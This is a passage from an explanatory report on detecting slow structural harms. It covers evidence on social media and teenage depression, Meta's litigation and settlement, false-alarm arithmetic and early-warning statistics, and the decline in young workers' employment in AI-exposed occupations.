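Nagata and colleagues followed 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10 for three years, comparing each child's social media use with their own usual level. Children who used it more than usual in one year tended to have more depressive symptoms in the next. The standardised effects were 0.07 in the second year and 0.09 in the third, which the researchers class as medium for this kind of study. There was no effect in the first year, at the start of which the children averaged about seven minutes a day. More depressive symptoms did not lead to more use later, which counts against Odgers's suggestion that the association arises because troubled children use social media more, at least at this age.

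In the same data, children who generally used social media a lot were no more depressed than those who generally used it little. If use did lasting damage, a gap between them should have appeared. Another event, such as losing a group of friends, could also make a child first spend more time online and later become depressed. In 2026, Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported a conflicting result from a larger British study. Among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, more time on social media did not predict more symptoms a year later.

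*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne between the ages of 12 and 19, adjusting for earlier depression, bullying, sleep and parental support. Using social media for more than two hours a day, compared with less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later. Among girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was 10.8 per 100. There was no clear pattern for self-harm.

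The result for younger girls is consistent with their being more vulnerable than the overall average suggests, but it is imprecise. Its plausible range, 2.7 to 18.9 extra cases, includes the overall figure of 6.3. About four-fifths of the participants also had some missing answers, which the researchers filled in statistically.

Hours of use may be a poor measure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* found that the early adolescents whose symptoms increased were those who reacted badly to seeing people who seemed better off, whatever their total use. Two girls can each spend two hours on Instagram, one messaging friends and the other looking at strangers' bodies, and most surveys would record the same use for both. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports Australian research suggesting that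 age at first use, along with what parents and schools do, could be as important as restricting access.

### Australia's age limit after three months

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Removing a whole age group at once would come close to the test that Felton wants, but so far the law has not done this.

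The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change, and 65.4% of the children said the law had made no difference to them.

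*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, but the researchers found no clear break at the age limit. The study had only 408 participants and was designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate one. The comparison could also miss changes in the social life of whole groups, because 15- and 16-year-olds share friends and the law would affect them together.

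There are hints of such a change in eSafety's survey. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. eSafety warns that publicity about the law may explain these declines. Less encouragingly, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

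One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it too early to call the policy a failure. The early results mainly test the platforms' age checks and provide little evidence about whether leaving social media would help. Both research teams planned further surveys for the end of 2026. Without waiting for those surveys, Britain announced similar restrictions in June 2026, and France's National Assembly has passed an age limit of 15.

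### What Meta's researchers found

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. A slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In another survey, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced the thoughts to Instagram.

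Facebook replied that the "one in three" referred to girls who already had body image problems and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. It added that struggling girls were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt on 11 of 12 difficulties, all except body image. These corrections are fair, and they also show the limits of the surveys. A girl who reports feeling worse after using Instagram cannot know how she would have felt in a year without it. The leak showed that the company had reason to investigate a particular group and mechanism two years before the public knew, although it did not prove that Instagram caused depression.

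Another survey measured harm that Meta's public figures missed. The company regularly published the tiny share of views that went to content that broke its rules. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, helped develop a 2021 survey that asked users what had happened to them in the past week, and one in eight users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance. A private message of that kind might break no rule and would barely change a percentage calculated from billions of views. Béjar testified in August 2026 that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

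The most serious allegation comes from court filings by American school districts, which became public in November 2025. They describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury that Meta carried out with the survey company Nielsen. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared staying silent to the conduct of tobacco companies.

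Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit, so those who already believed Facebook was bad for them may have felt better because they expected to. The objection is sound, but it applies to every quitting experiment, including the one Meta ran with academics later the same year. It was a reason to design a better study, but it hardly justified keeping this one private. The filings contain documents chosen by one side, so they may omit context that favours Meta.

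If Meta had published the study, it would have added little to what Allcott and his colleagues had already shown with outside funding. Only Meta could have run a large trial with teenagers and matched their moods to records of what each of them saw, but nothing made public so far shows that it did.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of personal-injury cases against social media companies. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that years of compulsive use from childhood had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed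 notice of appeal in July, repeating that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and that YouTube also planned to appeal.

Most of the next test cases ended before a verdict. By 30 October, Meta had settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

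New Mexico won its own case over harm to children, and courts there ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion. In October, a New Mexico judge also imposed a $25 billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, but that penalty is unrelated to teenage depression.

### The settlement with 47 states

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Journalists and officials reported totals between $12 billion and $18 billion. The payments in the court documents, which PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up, account for most of the difference between those totals.

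| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed yearly instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Instalments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum for these states** | **$17.21 billion** |

Texas settled separately for up to $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), which brings the total to roughly the $18 billion that Meta announced. Meta puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion, according to States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). That figure is higher than the court documents support for the 47 states and probably includes some of the Texas money. The states receive the conditional $5.02 billion only if rival platforms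 adopt similar limits and make comparable payments.

The product changes apply to users under 18, and most take effect within months. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications overnight or during school hours, by default
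- hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- stronger age checks, and an independent auditor

Messaging does not count towards the two-hour limit, nor do videos of at least 22 minutes. If YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat all accept equivalent rules, the limit falls to one hour per app, the two-hour maximum across Meta's apps remains, and the night block starts at 10pm. This condition is sensible because a teenager locked out of Instagram can otherwise open TikTok. The settlement also sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American.

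### Why the courts have not settled the science

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in the illness of one woman, K.G.M. A substantial factor need not be the main cause, and civil juries decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Even if the jurors were right about K.G.M., their verdict does not show whether such harm affects a few unusually vulnerable users or millions.

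The settlement is even weaker evidence. Meta denied liability, and the states claimed that it had misled the public and collected data on children under 13. They could have proved those claims without showing that Instagram caused the national rise in depression. Meta also had strong reasons to settle regardless of what the science showed. It had calculated that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible.

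The lawsuits blame features such as endless scrolling because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that these features can't be separated from the content. He argues that if every post on Instagram showed paint drying, nobody would be addicted. His concern is free speech, but his point also matters for working out what causes the harm. If the harm comes mainly from what girls see, a time limit will reduce it only in proportion to the hours removed.

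### Late detection, unproven harm, or a harm that averages hid

It remains unproven that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, and the college study suggests it caused a smaller share. But there is good evidence that it harms some teenagers. The experiments, the college study and the better long-term surveys mostly suggest harm, and several of them find larger effects in girls or younger adolescents. An average across all ages, both sexes and every kind of screen would hide such a group, as the national employment rate hid the furniture towns. The estimates for the most vulnerable teenagers are still too imprecise to show how many there are or how badly they are affected.

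Detection was also late, and company secrecy explains only part of the delay. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin published their study in 2022, but someone could have done much the same analysis by about 2009. Facebook had finished opening to colleges by 2006, the student health surveys were already running, and the archived home pages were public. Even in 2011, fewer than a quarter of American teenagers had a smartphone. A finding of modest harm among college students would have been a good reason to test the apps on younger users before nearly all of them had smartphones, though it would not have justified a ban for children.

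## What the four cases share and how to build a leading indicator

In all four cases someone raised the alarm years before anyone could show whether it was right. Choosing a single date for each event in the table takes some judgement. For example, Adrian Wood had warned about trade and less-skilled workers in 1994, and American paediatricians had warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011.

| | Chinese imports | Office offshoring | Local news | Social media and teenagers |
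|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 2000, Scott | 2006, Blinder | 1992, Kaiser's memo | 2017, Twenge |
| First strong study | 2013 | 2019 | 2014 | 2022 |
| First major response | None in time | None needed | 2024, state subsidies | 2025, Australia's age limit |
| Measure that moved first | Local exposure to imports | Working from home | Job-advertising revenue | Reported depression |
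| Who held the data | Government, in public | Almost nobody, for trade in services | Publishers | Platforms, for what teenagers saw |

The study came 13 years after the warning for both Chinese imports and offshoring, and 22 years after it for local news. The gap for social media was only five years because the warning came so late. Economists published the studies of imports and local news after most of the damage had happened.

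### Why detection failed

National averages hid the harm from Chinese imports and may still be hiding some of the harm from social media. Suppose a technology cuts the income of one person in twenty by 20%. Average income falls by about 1%, which an ordinary year of economic growth is enough to offset. A bigger sample would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't show that some people had lost a fifth of their income.

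Forecasters also tended to assume the answer to the most important question. In the International Trade Commission's model, every laid-off worker found a new job. Newspaper owners assumed that a growing online audience would eventually pay for reporting. Blinder counted the jobs that could move abroad but did not estimate how many employers would find it worthwhile to move them. Each could have checked the assumption against something observable at the time, such as the fate of coal towns, the price of an online advertisement or the existing trade in services.

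Secrecy delayed the research on newspapers and social media, because publishers and platforms held the most useful data. The failure over Chinese imports happened because no agency had the job of combining the data, which were public.

Many early warnings were easy to dismiss because they came from people with a stake in the outcome. Scott's opponents, for example, could attack both his motives and his arithmetic.

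The remedies differ because the causes do. Congress needed a list of vulnerable towns. Newspaper publishers had the warning and the data but no way to replace the income, so a better indicator would mainly have helped the governments and foundations that took so long to act. Researchers who study social media still disagree about causation, and better surveys alone will not settle that. The offshoring case lacked a count of the jobs actually moving abroad.

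### How often warnings are wrong

Three of these four warnings were at least partly right, but that proportion means little because all four are famous cases. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes with many more case histories.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first volume (2001), draws on histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. For each hazard, the chapter examines when the first credible warning came and when governments acted on it. The gap was often decades and occasionally more than a century. Researchers had shown by 1897 that benzene poisons bone marrow, yet serious restrictions came only in the 1960s and 1970s.

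The editors distinguish ignorance shared by a whole society from "institutional ignorance", in which somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not. They found institutional ignorance in most of their cases, and Congress's vote on China in 2000 is another example. They also describe governments that treated a lack of evidence as reassurance. British officials cited the lack of evidence that cows passed mad cow disease to their calves, but research on the question began only in 1989, three years after the disease was first identified, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

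The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including industrial mercury poisoning and hormone-disrupting chemicals in plastics. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings*, companies hid the evidence of risk in some of these cases, and scientists played it down in others.

The first volume contained only misses. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real.

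| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner's count can't support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They began with alleged false alarms rather than all warnings, so 4 in 88 is not an error rate. The total would rise to 36 if every undecided case proved harmless. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the underlying study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately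 cautious assumptions as facts. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened some British parents out of vaccinating their children, even though no government restricted the vaccine. Anyone judging an indicator should count that as a false alarm.

Allan Mazur used a fairer sample of 31 American health controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen them because they were controversial, when the evidence on many of them was still unsettled. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, reports that 18 of the warnings were true and 13, about four in ten, were false. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

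Mazur's finding about sources is a weak guide to any single case. Blinder, the Princeton professor, was wrong about mass job losses, while Scott, the campaigner, was right about the direction of the harm.

### Studying only the warnings that came true

Histories of ignored warnings can show that many harms were preceded by early warnings, but they can't show that early warnings are usually correct. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, industry disputes all of them, and 20 prove correct. A historian who studies only those 20 will find that industry disputed every one. That finding is accurate, but it won't help anyone identify the next correct warning, because industry also disputed the 80 that were wrong.

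Successful prevention distorts the record in the opposite direction, because an averted harm can look like one that was never coming. In 1974 chemists explained in *Nature* how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Regulators mostly waited for measurements. A satellite programme designed to monitor ozone detected a large loss, but its analysts distrusted the readings and set them aside. Scientists confirmed the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 through an experiment they were running for another purpose.

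Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which led to the phase-out of CFCs, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Yet ozone loss is among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed, because a 1994 book had presented it as one.

The ozone case is encouraging but unusually favourable. Scientists knew the mechanism and could measure the damage with instruments, and a small number of companies made the gases. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring the health of local democracy or the training of a profession. The more general lesson comes from the discarded satellite readings, where collecting the right data achieved nothing until somebody took a surprising result seriously.

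### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good indicator gives many false alarms when most institutions are healthy. Suppose 10 out of 100 institutions are failing, and an indicator flags 8 of them (80%) but also flags 9 of the 90 healthy ones (10%). More than half of its 17 alarms are false. If only 2 of the 100 were failing, the same indicator would give about 10 false alarms and fewer than 2 true ones.

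Readers can easily confuse the share of failing institutions that get flagged (80%) with the share of flagged institutions that are failing (47%). Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates it with a California trial in which an expert put the chance of a random person matching the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million. That is not the chance that the defendant was innocent, because among millions of people someone else might also match. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968.

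A second measure can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first's. In the table, both measures are assumed to have the error rates above, and the fractions are averages over many groups of 100.

| When to raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure warns | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Both measures warn | 6.4 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Either measure warns | 9.6 | 17.1 | 36% |
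| Both warn, but they share half their false alarms | 6.4 | 4.5 | 59% |

Requiring warnings from both measures removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it misses three or four failing institutions instead of two. Much of the benefit disappears if the same event can cause false alarms in both. For example, a recession reduces both a newspaper's advertising revenue and its page count, even when the paper is sound. A better second measure would draw on different information, such as whether an ageing owner has found a buyer.

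Another approach is to screen widely with a sensitive measure and then check what it flags more carefully. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this for harms from AI. A language model filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept 575,000. The researchers preferred to keep doubtful posts at this stage and remove false positives later. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, so the posts are more useful for spotting unfamiliar harms, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, than for estimating how common those harms are.

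Rowe and colleagues checked 100 posts by hand. Of the 50 that the filter had kept, 35 described a harm, and so did one of the 50 it had rejected. They therefore report that the filter caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts, or 97%. But kept posts made up half of that sample and only about a tenth of the whole collection. If one in 50 of the roughly five million rejected posts also described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 and caught only about 80%. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single rejected post, but it shows how much an unrepresentative test sample can overstate an indicator's accuracy.

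### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning sign that would work in almost any system, even if nobody understood the underlying problem. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare it to a ball in a well. After a push, the ball takes much longer to roll back to the bottom of a shallow well than a steep one.

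In the simplest version, x is the system's distance from its normal state:

x next year = a × (x this year) + random shock

variance of x = σ² ÷ (1 − a²)

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains a year later, and σ² is the variance of the shocks. a is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each year's value and the previous year's. If a is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone within a year and the variance of x is 1.3σ². If a is 0.9, the variance is 5.3σ². As a approaches 1, the system stops recovering and the variance grows without limit, as *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains with a similar example. A region nearing a tipping point might therefore take longer to recover from each factory closure, and its unemployment rate might swing more widely.

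This works only under particular conditions. The usual theory describes a system that moves slowly towards a threshold while small shocks keep disturbing it. A single large shock can push a system past the threshold without warning, and the same signals can appear in smooth declines that have no tipping point. The four cases fit the theory poorly. Chinese imports surged within a few years, and newspapers' loss of advertisers looks more like a steady decline than a system passing a tipping point.

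Social data series are also too short. Suppose a researcher has 40 years of annual figures, and the true autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in the first 20 years to 0.7 in the next 20. The typical error in estimating an autocorrelation a from n observations is roughly √((1 − a²) ÷ n), so the typical error in the difference between the two halves is about 0.25, which is larger than the actual rise of 0.2. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 126 years of data in each half.

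*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on honeybee colonies, which are far easier to monitor than a profession or a town. In the paper's models, a colony shrinks as more of its foragers die and collapses at a critical death rate, so the warning signs should appear. They appeared in a simulated record of 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, but detecting them reliably required longer records and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have. In temperature records from real hives, the signs barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better, but still not well.

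A researcher may also be watching the wrong variable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable behaviour elsewhere in a complex system can mask the signal from the part that is failing.

Dakos and colleagues reviewed two decades of case studies and found that most reported success, but Boettiger and Hastings had already given a reason to discount such a record. They simulated animal populations in constant conditions, with no threshold approaching, and some died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses, because several bad periods in a row look like slow recovery. Anyone who tests these signals only on systems known to have collapsed will count such cases as successes. For most institutions, knowing how they are funded and how they train people is a better starting point than a universal statistical signal.

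### A five-part test

The mistakes in the four cases suggest a test for a leading indicator of structural harm. Since the cases supplied the rules, the real trial of the test will be how it does on new ones. It has five parts:

1. Measure the funding or skills that the institution depends on.
2. Break the results down by group and place.
3. Pair exposure with outcomes.
4. Give independent researchers access to the data.
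5. Set a trigger in advance.

An institution's output can stay steady for years after its funding starts to fall, as the number of newspapers did. But funding also falls for ordinary reasons, such as a recession, so the indicator should track each source of income separately, as the job advertising figures did for newspapers.

Breaking results down reveals harms that averages hide, but it also multiplies false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy places, applying it to all 722 US commuting zones could produce up to 36 false alarms. Researchers can reduce this number by naming the most vulnerable groups beforehand, based on how they expect the harm to work. They can also wait for a second year of figures if the detection window allows.

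An exposure index shows where harm could occur, but detecting actual harm requires tracking outcomes. If outcomes are worsening faster in exposed places than elsewhere, that is a good reason to act. If exposure is high but outcomes are steady, as they were for many of Blinder's occupations, it makes sense to keep monitoring. Bad outcomes in places with little exposure suggest some other cause.

Independent access matters because regulators often depend on information owned by the companies they assess, as the European Environment Agency found. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, offers one remedy for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers without commercial interests who are studying a systemic risk, such as harm to children's well-being, can ask a national regulator to obtain a platform's internal data. Detailed rules for requests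 took effect in October 2025. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose an alternative.

This access would help outsiders investigate the questions Meta studied in private, although they would still have to know what to ask for. The law does not cover newspapers' accounts or employers' training records. For those, statistical agencies would probably have to add questions to their existing surveys.

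A trigger is a threshold set in advance, with a named response that follows when an indicator crosses it. For example, a state might promise to pay for one reporter in any county whose last newspaper loses a third of its newsroom within two years. Setting the trigger early lets people argue about it before anyone knows exactly who will lose by it. In 1988 a British expert committee on mad cow disease thought there might be a scientific case for keeping all cattle brains out of human food, but judged a ban politically unfeasible. Politicians would have found an existing rule harder to avoid.

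Choosing a threshold also means choosing how much proof to require. Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators could act on a scientific suspicion of harm, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. To set a trigger for social media, the US government would have had to choose between the Surgeon General's standard of proof and the National Academies' before the evidence arrived.

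Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that prominent AI rules can be revised but do not specify what information should prompt a revision. It is unclear, for example, what would lead the EU to change the list of high-risk uses in its AI Act. They say this is not necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. A fixed threshold also encourages manipulation, since a newspaper owner could lay off reporters to qualify for the subsidy. A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to start a small automatic response and a public review, while leaving larger measures to judgement.

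### What it costs to act on a false alarm

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so the US government decided to vaccinate the entire population. It had vaccinated 40 million people by December, when it suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. No swine flu epidemic followed. According to Hansen and Tickner, the federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

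One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer. Others feared that distributing it would then take too long. Stockpiling would have made the false alarm much less damaging, but it was safe only if officials could still distribute the vaccine within the detection window.

False alarms also do less visible harm. Mazur lists needless fear and a loss of credibility that makes the next real risk harder to handle. Hansen and Tickner reply that false alarms can have useful by-products, such as the national disease surveillance system that followed the swine flu programme. This is a weak argument for tolerating false alarms, because governments could have paid for that system directly.

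The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the 100 institutions in the earlier example are newspapers, and a state gives $100,000 to each one that an indicator flags. The grants save half of the failing papers that receive them. The table's low estimate of what a town loses when its paper closes is $650,000, the amount a closure adds to the cost of an average bond issue. The high estimate is $2 million.

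| When to give a grant | Cost of grants | Net gain at $650,000 per loss | Net gain at $2 million per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure warns | $1.70 million | $0.90 million | $6.30 million |
| Both measures warn | $0.73 million | $1.35 million | $5.67 million |
| Either measure warns | $2.67 million | $0.45 million | $6.93 million |

At the lower figure, the state does best by waiting until both measures give a warning. At the higher one, it should act when either does, even though nearly two-thirds of the grants then go to healthy papers. How well the grants work matters as much as the indicator. If they saved only a quarter of the failing papers, acting on one measure would lose $400,000 at the lower figure.

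Some responses are worthwhile even if the alarm is false. Blinder's warning would have justified collecting better data on trade in services, which economists needed anyway. Steering students away from computing because he gave programmers his highest score would have been a much worse mistake.

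## AI and entry-level work

In a large sample of American payroll records, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. The number in less exposed occupations rose by about 10%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and national unemployment is low. The fear is that firms are ceasing to train the people who would later supervise AI or take over from it. There is fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to get into exposed jobs, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. Hardly anyone is measuring whether those who get in still become experts.

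### How a profession could run out of experienced people

Junior accountants, programmers and lawyers do a lot of routine work, such as checking figures, fixing small bugs and searching documents. They learn the job by doing this work under supervision. If AI can do it more cheaply, employers have less reason to hire juniors, and in ten years there may be too few experienced people to notice the AI's mistakes or take over from it.

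Suppose a firm pays a trainee $70,000 a year, and supervision takes $20,000 of a senior colleague's time. The trainee does $80,000 worth of routine work, so training costs the firm $10,000 a year. Once an AI service can do the same work for $5,000, training effectively costs the firm $85,000. The firm may never get that money back, because a trained employee can leave for a competitor that trained nobody. Each firm would therefore rather let others do the training, even if all of them will need experienced staff later. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo developed a formal theory of this problem in 2025.

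Total employment could keep growing while this happened, because the young people turned away might all find other work. The damage would also take a long time to appear. A profession that hires 1,000 people a year, who each become fully experienced after ten years and retire after forty, would have 30,000 experienced members.

| Years after hiring changes | Experienced members if hiring falls by 20% | Experienced members if hiring stops |
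|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 15 | 29,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 26,000 | 10,000 |

A 20% cut in entry-level hiring causes a slow decline that later retirement could partly offset. Stopping entry-level hiring completely is far worse, and the profession would have to start again long before anyone noticed a shortage. To avoid ever losing more than a quarter of its 30,000 experienced members, it would have to resume hiring within seven and a half years, while it still had all of them.

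The fear rests on the assumption that, for a decade or more, AI will be good enough to do juniors' work but not good enough to work without senior supervision. If AI soon needs no expert supervision, a shortage of experts matters less. AI might also give firms a reason to keep hiring beginners by making them more productive. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites research in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced workers.

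### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

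Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations with an exposure index that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It rates each task in an occupation by whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. Like Blinder's index of offshorable jobs, the index measures only what is possible, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues pair it with data on actual employment.

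The study divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell to about 89% of its November 2022 level in the two most exposed groups and rose to about 110% in the other three. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81, employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier.

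This happened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both kinds of occupation, and by at least as much in the exposed ones. Reduced hiring fits the feared mechanism better than a wave of layoffs would.

Broader employment figures look healthy because young workers hold a small share of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 4%. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. A little over half of those jobs were in exposed occupations, so the shortfall among young workers in these occupations amounts to less than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

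### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Remote work may also have made firms reluctant to take on beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for other differences between them.

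| Adjustment | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Work from home | −15 points |
| Share of graduates | −9 points |
| All three together | −8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates seem to explain little, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes the result very little.

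The adjustment for education is harder to interpret because the payroll records can't show why graduates are struggling. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for college removes part of AI's effect, and the true figure is closer to 18 points. If graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as the pandemic disrupting their education, 9 points is the better estimate.

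Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Relative employment was back to its 2018–19 level by late 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the 17 points lost since then. But firms that overhired and kept the extra workers might hire few beginners for several years.

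The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the fall becomes noticeable only in 2024 once they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. They think other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

Finally, the ADP sample has too many large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The results from the two sources are close in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found similar jobs at smaller firms that the sample leaves out. If so, the 19% figure overstates the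 national loss of training.

### The strongest contrary findings

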